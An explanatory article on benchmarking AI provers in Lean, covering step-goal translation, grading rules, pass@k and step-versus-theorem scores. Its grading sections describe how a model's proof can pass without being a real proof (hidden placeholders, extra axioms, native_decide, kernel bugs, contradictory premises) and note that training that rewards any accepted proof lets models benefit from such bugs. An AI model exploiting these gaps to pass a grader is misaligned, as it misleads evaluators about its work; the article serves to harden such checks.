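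A person writing this theorem by hand would probably state the hypothesis "f is even" only once. It appears twice here because elaboration attaches local assumptions to each claim made under them. As a result, `hprev` only restates the definition of an even function and adds nothing. The differentiability premise is also unnecessary. Lean sets the derivative to 0 wherever a function has none, and if an even function has no derivative at x, it has none at −x either, so the equation becomes 0 = 0. In the textbook, f′(x) would be undefined at such a point. The Lean theorem is still a fair version of the step, but it also holds in cases that the textbook excludes.

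### Earlier claims become premises

The program adds each claim to the list of facts as soon as it has created that claim's step goal, without waiting for a proof and regardless of whether the model under test solved the goal. A model that fails the first goal of a seven-goal exercise therefore attempts the other six with the same facts as a model that solved it.

This makes failures much easier to locate, because every step in ProofGap gets its own result. In an ordinary attempt at a whole proof, an early error can spoil everything after it, and the evaluator learns nothing about the later steps.

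Deriving step goals from a written solution also removes much of what makes a proof hard to find. The solution already fixes the intermediate claims and their order, so the model doesn't have to plan, fit its steps together, or abandon a dead end and start again. Even a model that proves every step goal might not be able to solve the full exercise, and the models that Xie and colleagues tested solved far fewer complete exercises than step goals.

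Some selection remains. A step goal has 8.33 premises on average, and a model still has to work out which ones matter.

Supplying premises also creates a risk, because anything follows from contradictory premises. If the translator garbled an exercise's opening assumptions so that they contradicted each other, every step goal in the exercise would be provable from the contradiction, and Lean would accept the proofs. A false claim in the middle of a solution is less dangerous, because each Lean step goal comes with a reference proof that Lean has accepted, and a false claim cannot be proved from true premises. This protection works only if a claim has the same Lean form when it is a goal as when it is a later premise.

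### How faithful are the translations?

Everything above depends on the Lean statement meaning the same thing as the written solution. Xie and colleagues used GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, to translate the step goals into Lean. Several language-model reviewers, run separately, then compared each translation with the original problem and solution step. If any reviewer raised a possible error or ambiguity, the researchers kept the goal only if a person confirmed its meaning. Because the reviewers had the original text, they could in principle catch errors from any stage of the pipeline.

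The automatic checks before this review covered grammar, structure and variable binding. Xie and colleagues state that these checks "cannot guarantee" that a translation is fully correct in meaning. The reference proofs also do little to confirm meaning. They rule out mistranslations that make a goal unprovable, so any remaining errors are likely to leave the goal true but easier or different.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) gives an example of a translation into Lean that changes a statement's meaning. The original statement said that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. A model translated it almost word for word. But Lean defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition and lacks the identity. Requiring a reference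 proof would have caught this error, because the translated statement is false. Lean has similar conventions for derivatives and for division by zero, which it sets to 0. These can just as easily make a statement trivially true, and both derivatives and division are common in analysis.

ProofGap's review can miss errors because no person checks a translation that all the model reviewers pass. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this kind of review fails, though on whole theorem statements and with older models. In their test, a translation counted as faithful only if two language models agreed that it was. Among translations by the researchers' own system, human reviewers confirmed 54 errors that the models had caught. A human expert found 3 errors in a sample of 70 translations that the models had accepted, which suggests about 6 among all 131 accepted, so the models missed roughly one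 error in ten. The models also rejected 13 translations that most of the human reviewers considered faithful. ProofGap's procedure handles such false alarms well, since they go to a person and only take extra time.

Xie and colleagues do not report how many translations the reviewers flagged, or how many errors a person would find among the rest. If GPT-5.6-sol mistranslated 5% of the step goals and the reviewers missed a tenth of those, about 130 of the 26,116 goals would still be faulty. These would barely change an average score, but they are a good reason to read the original step before drawing conclusions from a single surprising failure. Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

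Human judgement is an imperfect standard here. *ReForm* (2025) reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in miniF2F (competition problems) and 38.5% of those in ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics). Another review, which Hui and colleagues cite, found discrepancies in more than half of miniF2F. The gap between the two miniF2F figures suggests that people also disagree about what counts as an error.

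GPT-5.6-sol is also one of the models that Xie and colleagues tested. It may prove statements more easily when they are in its own phrasing, but the paper does not test for this.

### Compared with cutting up a Lean proof

FormalML avoids this translation problem because it takes its premises and conclusions directly from Lean's proof states. A step goal can misrepresent the original proof only if the extraction tool makes an error. FormalML's weakness is that its steps were written by Lean authors with Lean's commands and library in mind.

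ProofGap's steps are closer to how people argue on paper, and each step goal keeps a link to its place in the written solution. The steps vary in size, however. One sentence can produce several step goals, and the reference proofs range from one line of Lean to 16 or more. A step that a textbook author considered obvious may be long and fiddly to prove in Lean, so a failure may reflect how Lean represents the mathematics as much as any weakness in reasoning.

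A model can sometimes bypass the intended step, as in FormalML. It could ignore the extra premise in one of ProofGap's Backward goals, but proving the current goal without the solver's reduction is usually harder than using it.

Written solutions can supply step goals in subjects that nobody has yet formalized, whereas Yang and colleagues needed two existing Lean projects. However, Hui and colleagues designed their languages around Demidovich's book, and they note that elaboration depends on the conventions of each field, so a book on algebra would need new rules for its notation. Existing Lean proofs are the better source for testing whether a model can help people write Lean, because they contain the goals such people face. Written solutions are better for testing whether a model can justify the steps in a textbook, provided someone checks a random sample of the translations, including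 those that no reviewer flagged.

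## Setting and grading a single step

Lean either accepts or rejects a proof of a step goal. Before counting an acceptance as a pass, an evaluator has to decide what the model may see, how many attempts it gets, and what to check besides error messages. Xie and colleagues describe these choices for ProofGap in enough detail to follow one attempt from start to finish.

### One attempt, from prompt to verdict

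The model receives the beginning of a Lean file, which contains the imports, the definitions, the statements of earlier step goals from the same exercise, and the statement to prove. Xie and colleagues blank out the proofs of all the step goals and cut the file off after the statement to prove, so that later statements don't reveal the direction of the solution. They also withhold the textbook sentence behind the step, the reference proof, and the length of that proof.

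For step 2 of the running example, the end of the prompt would look roughly like this:

```lean
theorem step1 (a b : ℝ) :
    a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 = (a - b) ^ 2 := by
  -- proof omitted

theorem step2 (a b : ℝ)
    (h : a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 = (a - b) ^ 2) :
    a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 ≥ 0 := by
  -- write this proof
```

The model returns a replacement for everything after the last `by`, such as:

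```lean
  rw [h]
  exact sq_nonneg (a - b)
```

The grader pastes the model's submission into the original file and leaves the rest unchanged. Since the model never submits the statement, it cannot swap in an easier one. Lean then compiles the file in a fresh process, so one attempt cannot use anything another left behind.

A proof that compiles still fails if it contains `sorry` or its synonym `admit`, uses `axiom` or `constant` to declare something true without proof, or uses `run_tac` to run arbitrary code. The grader also traces everything the theorem depends on and rejects the proof if it finds a `sorry` anywhere.

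The trace is necessary because a tactic can insert a `sorry` that never appears in the text. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how this happened with `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem to use. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, `apply?` could leave a silent placeholder, and a particular type error then made Lean drop the whole theorem without a warning. The file appeared to compile, although the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, depended on this bug, and searching them for "sorry" would have found nothing. A check that looks up the finished theorem by name, as ProofGap's does, should reject these proofs because the theorem does not exist.

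Xie and colleagues also fix the software versions, Lean 4.29.0-rc6 and one particular revision of Mathlib, because both change quickly. *The Footprint Moved* reports that when the site Artificial Wasteland rechecked 26 of its own Lean files with a newer release, two no longer compiled. Fixed versions give every model the same library, though a model that learned theorem names from a different revision is still at a disadvantage.

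### Why any valid proof should count

Most steps have many correct proofs, so comparing the model's proof with the reference proof would be quicker than running Lean but less reliable. For step 2, a model could skip the rewrite and write `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (b - a)]`, which gives an arithmetic tactic the fact that (b − a)² is non-negative. Lean accepts this proof, though it shares little text with the two-line proof above.

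Giving partial credit for similar text would not help. If a model wrote `sq_nonneg (a + b)` in the second line of that proof, the line would differ from the correct version by one character, and Lean would rightly reject it. Text comparison can reward a near-copy that proves nothing, and it penalizes a model for proving the step a different way. Xie and colleagues therefore treat the reference proof as one solution among many. As a result, a pass doesn't show that the model used the textbook's method.

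### Several attempts at one step

A model can write a different proof each time, so Xie and colleagues collect eight attempts per step goal. From these they estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a goal and Lean accepts c of them, the estimate for that goal is:

```text
1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all goals.

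Suppose Lean accepts 2 of 8 attempts, and k is 3. There are C(8, 3) = 56 ways to choose three of the eight attempts, and C(6, 3) = 20 of those choices contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 20/56 = 0.64. If there are fewer than k failures, every choice includes a success and the estimate is 1.

Simpler methods give worse estimates. Using only the first three attempts gives 0 or 1, depending on whether they include a success. Treating the observed rate of 2 in 8 as the model's true success rate gives 1 − 0.75³ = 0.58, and such estimates are too low on average. The formula uses all eight attempts and is unbiased if they are independent.

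The score depends heavily on k. In this example, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@8 is 1. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts gets the same pass@8 as one that succeeds every time. A larger k makes sense when Lean can pick out the successful attempt for the user, while pass@1 better describes how reliable a single answer is.

### Standard automation as a baseline

Lean's standard tactics can solve some step goals with a single word, and a model that has learned to write that word will get credit for it. An evaluator should therefore run these tactics on every goal first.

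Xie and colleagues tried eight tactics. The strongest, a general proof-search tactic called `aesop`, solved 9.67% of the goals, and none of the others solved more than 2.85%. Together, the eight solved 2,925 of the 26,116 goals, or 11.20%. Also reporting a model's score on the remaining 23,191 goals shows how much the model adds to what the tactics can do. For example, the best of three small specialized provers proved 35.39% of all the goals within eight attempts, but only 27.48% of those the tactics left unsolved.

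### What a failure shows

A model with a correct idea can still fail if it runs out of tokens or time. ProofGap caps each attempt at 8,192 output tokens, which may be too few for a long proof. Some tactics search for a proof and can take so long that they exceed a time limit. Evaluators should set both limits in advance, apply them to every model and publish them. For the Lean test, Xie and colleagues give the token cap but no time limit, although they count timeouts as failures.

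For the score, it is reasonable to count every unsuccessful attempt as a failure. For diagnosis, the evaluator needs to know what went wrong:

| Result | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | The reply has no proof in the required field, or breaks off at the token cap | A problem with format or length |
| Timeout | A tactic is still searching when time runs out | The approach may be valid but too slow |
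| Unsupported input | The checker's solver does not cover an expression in the step | A limit of the checker |
| Unknown name | `exact sq_is_nonneg (a - b)` | The model may have the right idea but the wrong name |
| Invalid inference | `exact sq_nonneg (a + b)` | The fact offered does not prove the goal |

Unsupported input is mainly an issue for checkers with built-in solvers. Xie and colleagues also released a version of ProofGap in its own small proof language, and that version's checker returns "unknown" when its solver cannot handle an expression. The checker also reports syntax errors, unfinished cases and invalid steps separately, whereas the Lean results combine all failures.

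None of these failures shows that the step is false. In ProofGap's own language, the solver and an agent running GPT-5.6-sol together proved 7,727 goals and left 18,389 unproved. Xie and colleagues do not count the unproved goals as false, and the Lean version of each has a reference proof. To show that a step is false, an evaluator needs a counterexample, such as a = b = 1 for the claim 2ab ≤ 0, or a proof of its negation.

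### When Lean proves the wrong statement

A pass certifies that the formal statement follows from its premises, but not that the statement matches the intended claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting claims of formal verification, gives the example of a faulty attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It claims that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers.

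A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than a reader expects. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers written by a model, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. According to Xena, in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

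Benchmarks have similar problems. In June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues published an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks, none of which consists of step goals. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions, with 10,318 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the checks established a definite defect, such as a counterexample, contradictory premises or an unsound axiom. Neither figure is an error rate, because many versions contain the same problems. ProverBench alone accounts for 208 of the definite defects, mostly because of axioms.

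Most warnings are for possible rather than proven errors. The most common type, with 1,518 cases, is a division where the checker could not confirm that the denominator is nonzero. Another 796 are for subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean returns 0 if the answer would be negative, so 1 − 4 is 0.

One example is a problem from the FormalMATH benchmark, which asks for a proof that every number of the form a² + 1 is also of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true, because b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1. For instance, 2 has the first form with a = 1 and the second with b = 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where 1 − 4 is 0, so b = 1 gives 5 instead of 2. No other b gives 2 either, so the formal statement is false and no model can prove it.

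Defects of this kind make models look worse than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with proven defects that made them impossible, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved 3 and the other solved 2. Statements that leave out part of the original problem are usually easier to prove, so they make models look better than they are. Provers scored lower when the researchers tested them on a version of the ProofNet benchmark with such statements repaired. ProofGap's reference proofs rule out impossible goals, so defective statements would mainly inflate its scores.

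Language models can help find bad statements, as long as people check the results. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. One easy precaution is to turn off Lean's `autoImplicit` setting. When it is on, Lean may treat a misspelled or undeclared symbol as a new variable instead of reporting an error.

### When the premises contradict each other

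An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of counting problems, had a statement with contradictory premises. The problem was about an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N, which the translator wrote in Lean as "no number smaller than N is a period". Lean counts 0 as a number, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is always a period. The premise could therefore never hold, and a model could prove the theorem whatever its conclusion was.

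An evaluator can check for contradictory premises by using an automated prover to try to derive a contradiction from the premises alone. If the prover finds one in the premises of a complete theorem, the theorem's statement is almost certainly wrong. The premises may still be contradictory even if the prover fails, because some contradictions are harder to find.

Step goals need more care, because some have contradictory premises for good reason. In a proof by contradiction, the author assumes the opposite of the theorem and works towards something impossible, so every step goal from that part of the proof includes the false assumption. In the earlier example with four equations, for instance, the author assumes that a + b + c + d = 0 to show that the sum is not zero. Discarding such goals would remove an ordinary kind of reasoning from the test. But a model could solve any of them by finding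 the contradiction directly, so the evaluator should label these goals and read some of the accepted proofs.

### Axioms

Lean lets anyone add an axiom, and a theorem can then depend on it without containing a `sorry`. According to The Lean Language Reference, the user should list the axioms a theorem depends on and confirm that only Lean's three standard ones appear: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

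ProofGap's rules cover part of this. They stop a model from declaring an axiom and catch any `sorry`, but Xie and colleagues do not mention comparing the remaining axioms with a list of permitted ones. This leaves room for `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code and trusting the answer. It is not among the banned commands they name. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that bugs in compiled code have allowed proofs of false statements, and advise evaluators to ban or restrict the tactic.

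A list of permitted axioms is safer than a list of forbidden ones. According to Axiom Math's *verify proof* documentation, the axioms behind `native_decide` changed in Lean 4.29.0, the release series that ProofGap uses. A grader that searched for the old names would miss the new ones, but one that permitted only the three standard axioms would reject proofs that use either.

### Defects in the checker

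How much checking a proof needs depends partly on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The current guidance recommends a tool called `comparator` for any proof that might be malicious. The earlier guidance, for ProofGap's Lean release, reserved it for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes.

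| Check | What it can catch | In ProofGap's published protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the file | Unfinished proofs and ordinary tactic bugs | Yes |
| List the axioms | Hidden `sorry` and nonstandard axioms | In part |
| Replay the stored proof through the kernel | Theorems that code added without a kernel check | Not mentioned |
| Run `comparator` | Code that changes how Lean reads the statement | Not mentioned |
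| Use a second kernel | Bugs in Lean's own kernel | Not mentioned |

To use `comparator`, the evaluator writes the statement in a trusted file and lists the permitted axioms. The tool builds the model's proof in a sandbox, exports it, checks it outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. ProofGap gets some of this protection by pasting in only the body of the proof. It uses a fresh process to keep attempts separate, but the tactics in an attempt still run in the same process as the kernel that checks the proof.

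That matters because the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited one bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. Lean 4.32.2 fixed the Lean bug. According to its release notes (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026), even `comparator` did not protect against it. ProofGap uses a version of Lean from before the fix. However, the exploit requires code that sends definitions directly to the kernel, and the ban on `run_tac` blocks one obvious way to run such code.

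Specialists disagree about how much a second kernel helps. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with a specialized AI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Those bugs were found by a deliberate search, so Paulson's point about real proofs may still stand. But they show that a second kernel can catch errors the first misses, provided both are up to date.

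For most step scores, a kernel bug is a much smaller worry than a bad statement. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unprompted. But the `apply?` cases show that a model can benefit from a bug even without trying to exploit it, especially if its training rewards any proof that the grader accepts.

A second kernel is also quick and easy to run. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included four additional kernels, and one command runs them all. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them, con-leche, can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. An evaluator who has to stay on an older Lean release to keep scores comparable can export the accepted proofs and check them with a current external kernel.

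## Combining step scores and comparing them with whole-proof success

After Lean grades every attempt, the evaluator knows which step goals the model proved for each theorem. There are two reasonable ways to average these results into one score. ProofGap has the most detailed data on how well either score predicts whole-proof success, the share of complete theorems that a model proves.

### Two averages

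Suppose a model proves six of theorem A's eight step goals and neither of theorem B's two. Its score over all ten steps is 60%. Its step coverage, the share of one theorem's step goals that it proves, is 75% for A and 0% for B, so its average coverage is 37.5%.

In general, if there are N theorems and the model proves sᵢ of the nᵢ step goals of theorem i, then:

```text
average over steps  =  (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N)
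average coverage    =  (s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂ + … + s_N/n_N) / N
```

The average over steps estimates how often the model will prove a random step, and average coverage estimates how much of a typical theorem it will prove. Xie and colleagues report both for ProofGap, and count a step as proved if Lean accepts at least one of eight attempts.

The average over steps is higher than coverage when a model does better on theorems with many steps. It was higher for all three provers run on the full test, by about 4 percentage points. The best of them scored 35.39% over steps and 31.15% on coverage. The paper does not explain the difference. Longer solutions may have smaller steps, or contain more of the chained inequalities that ProofGap splits into extra, easy goals.

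### Steps and theorems in ProofGap

Xie and colleagues also asked each model to prove the complete theorem of every exercise from the original premises, without the intermediate claims. The models had eight attempts at each step goal and theorem. Three small provers trained to write Lean took the whole test. These provers and five general-purpose models also attempted a subset of 280 step goals, each from a different exercise, and the 280 complete theorems.

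| Model | Steps, 1 attempt | Steps, 8 attempts | Theorems, 1 attempt | Theorems, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full set** | | | | |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 26.60% | 35.39% | 2.17% | 4.28% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 26.12% | 33.27% | 1.92% | 3.32% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 25.56% | 31.99% | 1.74% | 2.92% |
| **280-item subset** | | | | |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 29.74% | 39.29% | 3.97% | 7.14% |
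| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 30.28% | 39.64% | 4.06% | 5.71% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 30.15% | 35.71% | 2.41% | 4.29% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 79.29% | 87.86% | 12.99% | 21.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.50% | 87.86% | 8.21% | 13.93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 70.71% | 81.07% | 7.14% | 8.93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.50% | 67.50% | 2.86% | 5.00% |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.86% | 65.00% | 1.79% | 3.21% |

Every model proved far more steps than theorems, and the models rank differently on the two measures. All five general models beat all three specialized provers on steps, usually by a wide margin. But Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a specialized prover, proved 20 of the 280 complete theorems, ahead of two general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 14 and GLM-5.2 with 9.

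GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 246 of the 280 steps, but GPT-5.6-sol proved 60 theorems and Claude Opus 4.8 proved 39. A gap of 21 theorems is larger than chance would usually produce in a sample this size. The gap does not seem to come from GPT-5.6-sol being better at hard steps, since it proved 42 of the 70 step goals whose reference proofs run to 16 lines or more, while Claude Opus 4.8 proved 46.

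Those long steps account for most of the differences among the general models. Where the reference proof has one or two lines, all five proved at least 97% of the step goals. At 16 lines or more, the scores range from 65.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 down to 11.4% for GLM-5.2. The subset contains ten step goals for each combination of seven topics and four lengths, so a quarter of its goals are long steps. A different mix of lengths would change the models' averages, and their scores would be nearly the same on a test made only of short steps.

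The gap between steps and theorems also varies by topic:

| Topic | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, full set: steps / theorems | GPT-5.6-sol, subset: steps / theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Functions, limits and continuity | 44.4% / 8.9% | 95.0% / 55.0% |
| Single-variable differentiation | 35.1% / 4.7% | 90.0% / 20.0% |
| Indefinite and definite integrals | 32.4% / 1.8% | 90.0% / 2.5% |
| Series | 31.1% / 3.5% | 90.0% / 17.5% |
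| Multivariable differentiation | 40.2% / 3.1% | 90.0% / 25.0% |
| Parameter integrals | 20.4% / 1.0% | 77.5% / 7.5% |
| Multiple, line and surface integrals | 36.8% / 3.9% | 82.5% / 22.5% |

The gap between step and theorem success is widest for integrals, where GPT-5.6-sol proved 36 of 40 steps but only 1 of 40 theorems. For functions and limits, it proved 38 steps and 22 theorems. Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to choosing lemmas, handling side conditions and putting the proof together. It is unclear why these difficulties would be so much worse for integrals, and with 40 exercises per topic, the percentages are rough.

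Step scores put the seven topics in the same order for all three specialized provers, with parameter integrals far below the rest. The general models had less trouble with parameter integrals, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the same on them as on the whole subset. Step length may explain part of the difference, because the subset gives every topic the same mix of long and short steps, while parameter integrals may have longer steps than other topics in the full set.

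These models date from mid-2026 or earlier, so their scores are useful as evidence of how success on steps relates to success on whole theorems, but not as a guide to the best current systems.

### Partial progress, and theorems proved without all their steps

An outcome score gives zero to every failed theorem. Step coverage separates the failures:

| | Goedel | DeepSeek | Kimina |
|---|---|---|---|
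| **Among theorems the model failed** | | | |
| At least one step proved | 78.03% | 75.88% | 72.39% |
| At least half the steps proved | 22.59% | 20.24% | 18.79% |
| At least three quarters proved | 4.99% | 4.46% | 4.68% |
| Average coverage | 29.19% | 27.51% | 26.08% |
| **Among theorems the model proved** | | | |
| Average coverage | 75.07% | 75.94% | 79.12% |

The top row is weaker evidence of progress than it appears, because Lean's standard tactics alone solve 11.20% of the step goals. With 8.66 steps per exercise, about 64% of exercises would contain at least one such goal if these goals were spread at random. Proving half or three quarters of the steps is better evidence, but fewer than one in twenty failed theorems had three quarters of their steps proved.

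The bottom row is more surprising. When a model proved a theorem, it had on average failed to prove a fifth to a quarter of that theorem's steps. If the textbook's steps were the only way to prove the theorem, coverage should be close to 100%.

Bad luck in sampling can explain only a little of this. Suppose a model proves an eight-step theorem by the textbook route on one attempt in eight. If the steps are about equally hard, it must get each one right about 77% of the time, so it would almost never fail the same step eight times in a row. A single very hard step could still go unproved, but that would lower coverage by only an eighth.

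A more likely explanation is that the model proved the theorem a different way. A textbook might prove that n² + n is always even by factoring it as n(n + 1) and noting that one of two consecutive numbers is even. A Lean proof can instead check even and odd n separately, without factoring. Some step goals are also harder than the theorem requires, because the textbook proves a stronger claim than it needs or because the Lean translation adds conditions. Xie and colleagues do not compare the accepted proofs with the textbook solutions, so they cannot say how often each happened. The three provers also solved few theorems, about 129, 100 and 88 by the reported percentages.

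A model may therefore be able to prove a theorem despite low coverage. High coverage is still a good sign, since the theorems that models proved had more than twice the coverage of those they failed to prove. Some of that association must come from easy exercises, where both the steps and the theorem are easy to prove.

### The product rule

We can estimate whole-proof success from step scores with a simple calculation. Suppose a proof has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting all n right is pⁿ, so even a high step score can lead to a low whole-proof success rate. At 95% per step, a 20-step proof succeeds about 36% of the time.

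ProofGap's results allow a rough test of multiplying step success rates to predict whole-proof success. Its exercises average 8.66 steps. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, the weaker prover, succeeds on 35.4% of steps, so the rule predicts that it will prove about 0.01% of theorems. It proved 4.28%, some 350 times as many. For the stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8, the step success rate is 87.9% and the rule predicts 33%, which is higher than the 21.43% and 13.93% they achieved.

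Those figures use the best of eight attempts, which is not quite fair to the rule. A model can prove one step on its second attempt and another on its seventh, but a whole proof has to get everything right at once. Single attempts give a closer match for the three strongest models, though not for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Model | Predicted, 1 attempt | Observed | Predicted, 8 attempts | Observed |
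|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B (full set) | 0.001% | 2.17% | 0.01% | 4.28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.2% | 1.79% | 2.4% | 3.21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.4% | 2.86% | 3.3% | 5.00% |
| Kimi-K3 | 5.0% | 7.14% | 16% | 8.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 8.21% | 33% | 13.93% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 13% | 12.99% | 33% | 21.43% |

The near-perfect match for GPT-5.6-sol on one attempt is probably luck, because several errors pull in opposite directions.

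Differences between theorems push the true success rate above the prediction. If half the theorems had 2 steps and half had 15, the average would still be close to 8.66, but a prover with p = 0.354 would prove an eighth of the short ones, which is about 6% of all theorems instead of 0.01%. Uneven difficulty also raises the rate. In the extreme case, where about 35% of theorems had only easy steps and the rest had only impossible ones, the prover would solve about 35%. Proofs that bypass the textbook's steps raise the rate further. When the prediction is almost zero, any of these effects can be much larger than the prediction itself.

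Differences between the steps of one theorem have the opposite effect and make the rule's prediction too high. If a model always proves one of two steps and proves the other 50% of the time, its average is 75%. The rule predicts that it will prove both 0.75² = 56% of the time, but the true rate is 50%. Typical solutions may well be uneven in this way, with several routine steps and one long one.

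The true rate is also lower because models have to work without the supplied intermediate claims. This matters most for strong models, which can prove nearly every step they are given.

It is hard to say how much of their shortfall comes from this, because the comparison mixes two samples. The 8.66 steps are an average over the full set, while the scores come from the 280-item subset. Xie and colleagues built that subset by drawing step goals, so an exercise with many steps was more likely to be included. If the subset's exercises average 12 steps, the eight-attempt prediction falls to 21%, almost exactly GPT-5.6-sol's score. However, all three specialized provers did better on the subset's theorems than on the full set, so the subset's theorems do not seem unusually hard.

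### Corrupting the numbers in correct proofs

In *SCOPE*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested the rule under more controlled conditions. They took 2,617 correct Lean proofs of machine-generated problems, mostly induction identities and inequalities. Each proof fills a fixed template with a list of whole numbers, such as coefficients, exponents and constants. Zhou and Li kept each number with probability p and otherwise replaced it with a random one of similar size. They varied p from 0.99 to 0.50 and had Lean check the results. If every number matters, a proof with k numbers should still pass with probability pᵏ.

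Over 3,570 trials, the rule predicted that 53.0% of the proofs would pass, and 55.8% did. The extra passes came from numbers that the proofs did not depend on. Every change to a coefficient or an exponent broke the proof, but some multipliers in the inequality proofs could change freely. In the running example, the tactic `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]` proves that 2ab ≤ a² + b², and it still works if `a - b` becomes `3 * (a - b)`, because the tactic can rescale the inequality. Zhou and Li therefore revise the rule's exponent to count only the numbers that a proof depends on.

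This is good evidence that one wrong part usually makes a formal proof fail, but not that a model's mistakes are independent, because the experimenters made the corruptions independent of one another. Their checks of the rule on a model's own output are weak. On 20 held-out problems, a small language model wrote each number correctly about 79% of the time, and its proofs had 14.9 numbers on average, so the rule predicts that 3.1% will pass. One of the 20 passed, which is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. On the 181 inequality problems in the main test, the model got only about 9% of the numbers right. The rule predicts almost no passes, and there were none, but with so few correct numbers nearly any rule would predict the same.

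The same model predicted 96.37% of the tokens in held-out examples correctly, but none of its 218 test proofs passed.

Other results from Zhou and Li are evidence against independence. In a later version of the system, the model only chose a sequence of operations, and a program wrote the Lean text. This version proved 117 of the 218 problems. In all 101 failures, the first mistake came at the last operation. A typical solution had about six operations, so the model chose correctly about 92% of the time on average. Under the product rule, it would have solved 62% of the problems. It actually solved 54%, because the failures all came from the last operation.

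The average also didn't show how to fix the problem. The last decision depended on a number that the system gave the model one step late. When Zhou and Li supplied the current value and retrained the model, it proved 191 problems.

### Unequal budgets

ProofGap allows eight attempts at each target, whether the target is a single step or a whole theorem. An average exercise therefore gets about 69 attempts across its steps but only 8 at its theorem. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not control for computing effort per exercise.

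More attempts at the theorems would probably narrow the gap. From one attempt to eight, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's step score rose by a third and its theorem score doubled. GPT-5.6-sol's step score rose by 11% and its theorem score by 65%, in relative terms. It is unknown how much higher the theorem scores would be with 69 attempts.

The token cap also disadvantages whole proofs. A complete theorem must fit in the same 8,192 tokens as a one-line step, whereas one attempt at each of an exercise's steps can use a total of about 71,000 tokens. If the cap cut off many whole proofs, lack of space would explain some of the gap. The paper does not report how often this happened. A fairer test would give the theorem the same total number of attempts and tokens as all its steps together.

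### More attempts, longer segments and more reasoning in FormalML

FormalML's results show how much a step score depends on the number of attempts, though it has no whole-theorem scores for comparison. Yang and colleagues tested specialized provers with at most about 8 billion parameters, including STP, which was trained partly by generating its own conjectures and trying to prove them.

| Prover | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 32 attempts |
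|---|---|---|---|
| STP | 26.96% | 48.98% | 63.21% |
| Leanabell-Prover | 24.10% | 45.68% | 58.07% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 21.41% | 40.88% | 59.25% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 20.21% | 34.01% | 49.26% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with written reasoning | 18.43% | 28.54% | 39.50% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, without | 16.85% | 37.61% | 62.06% |

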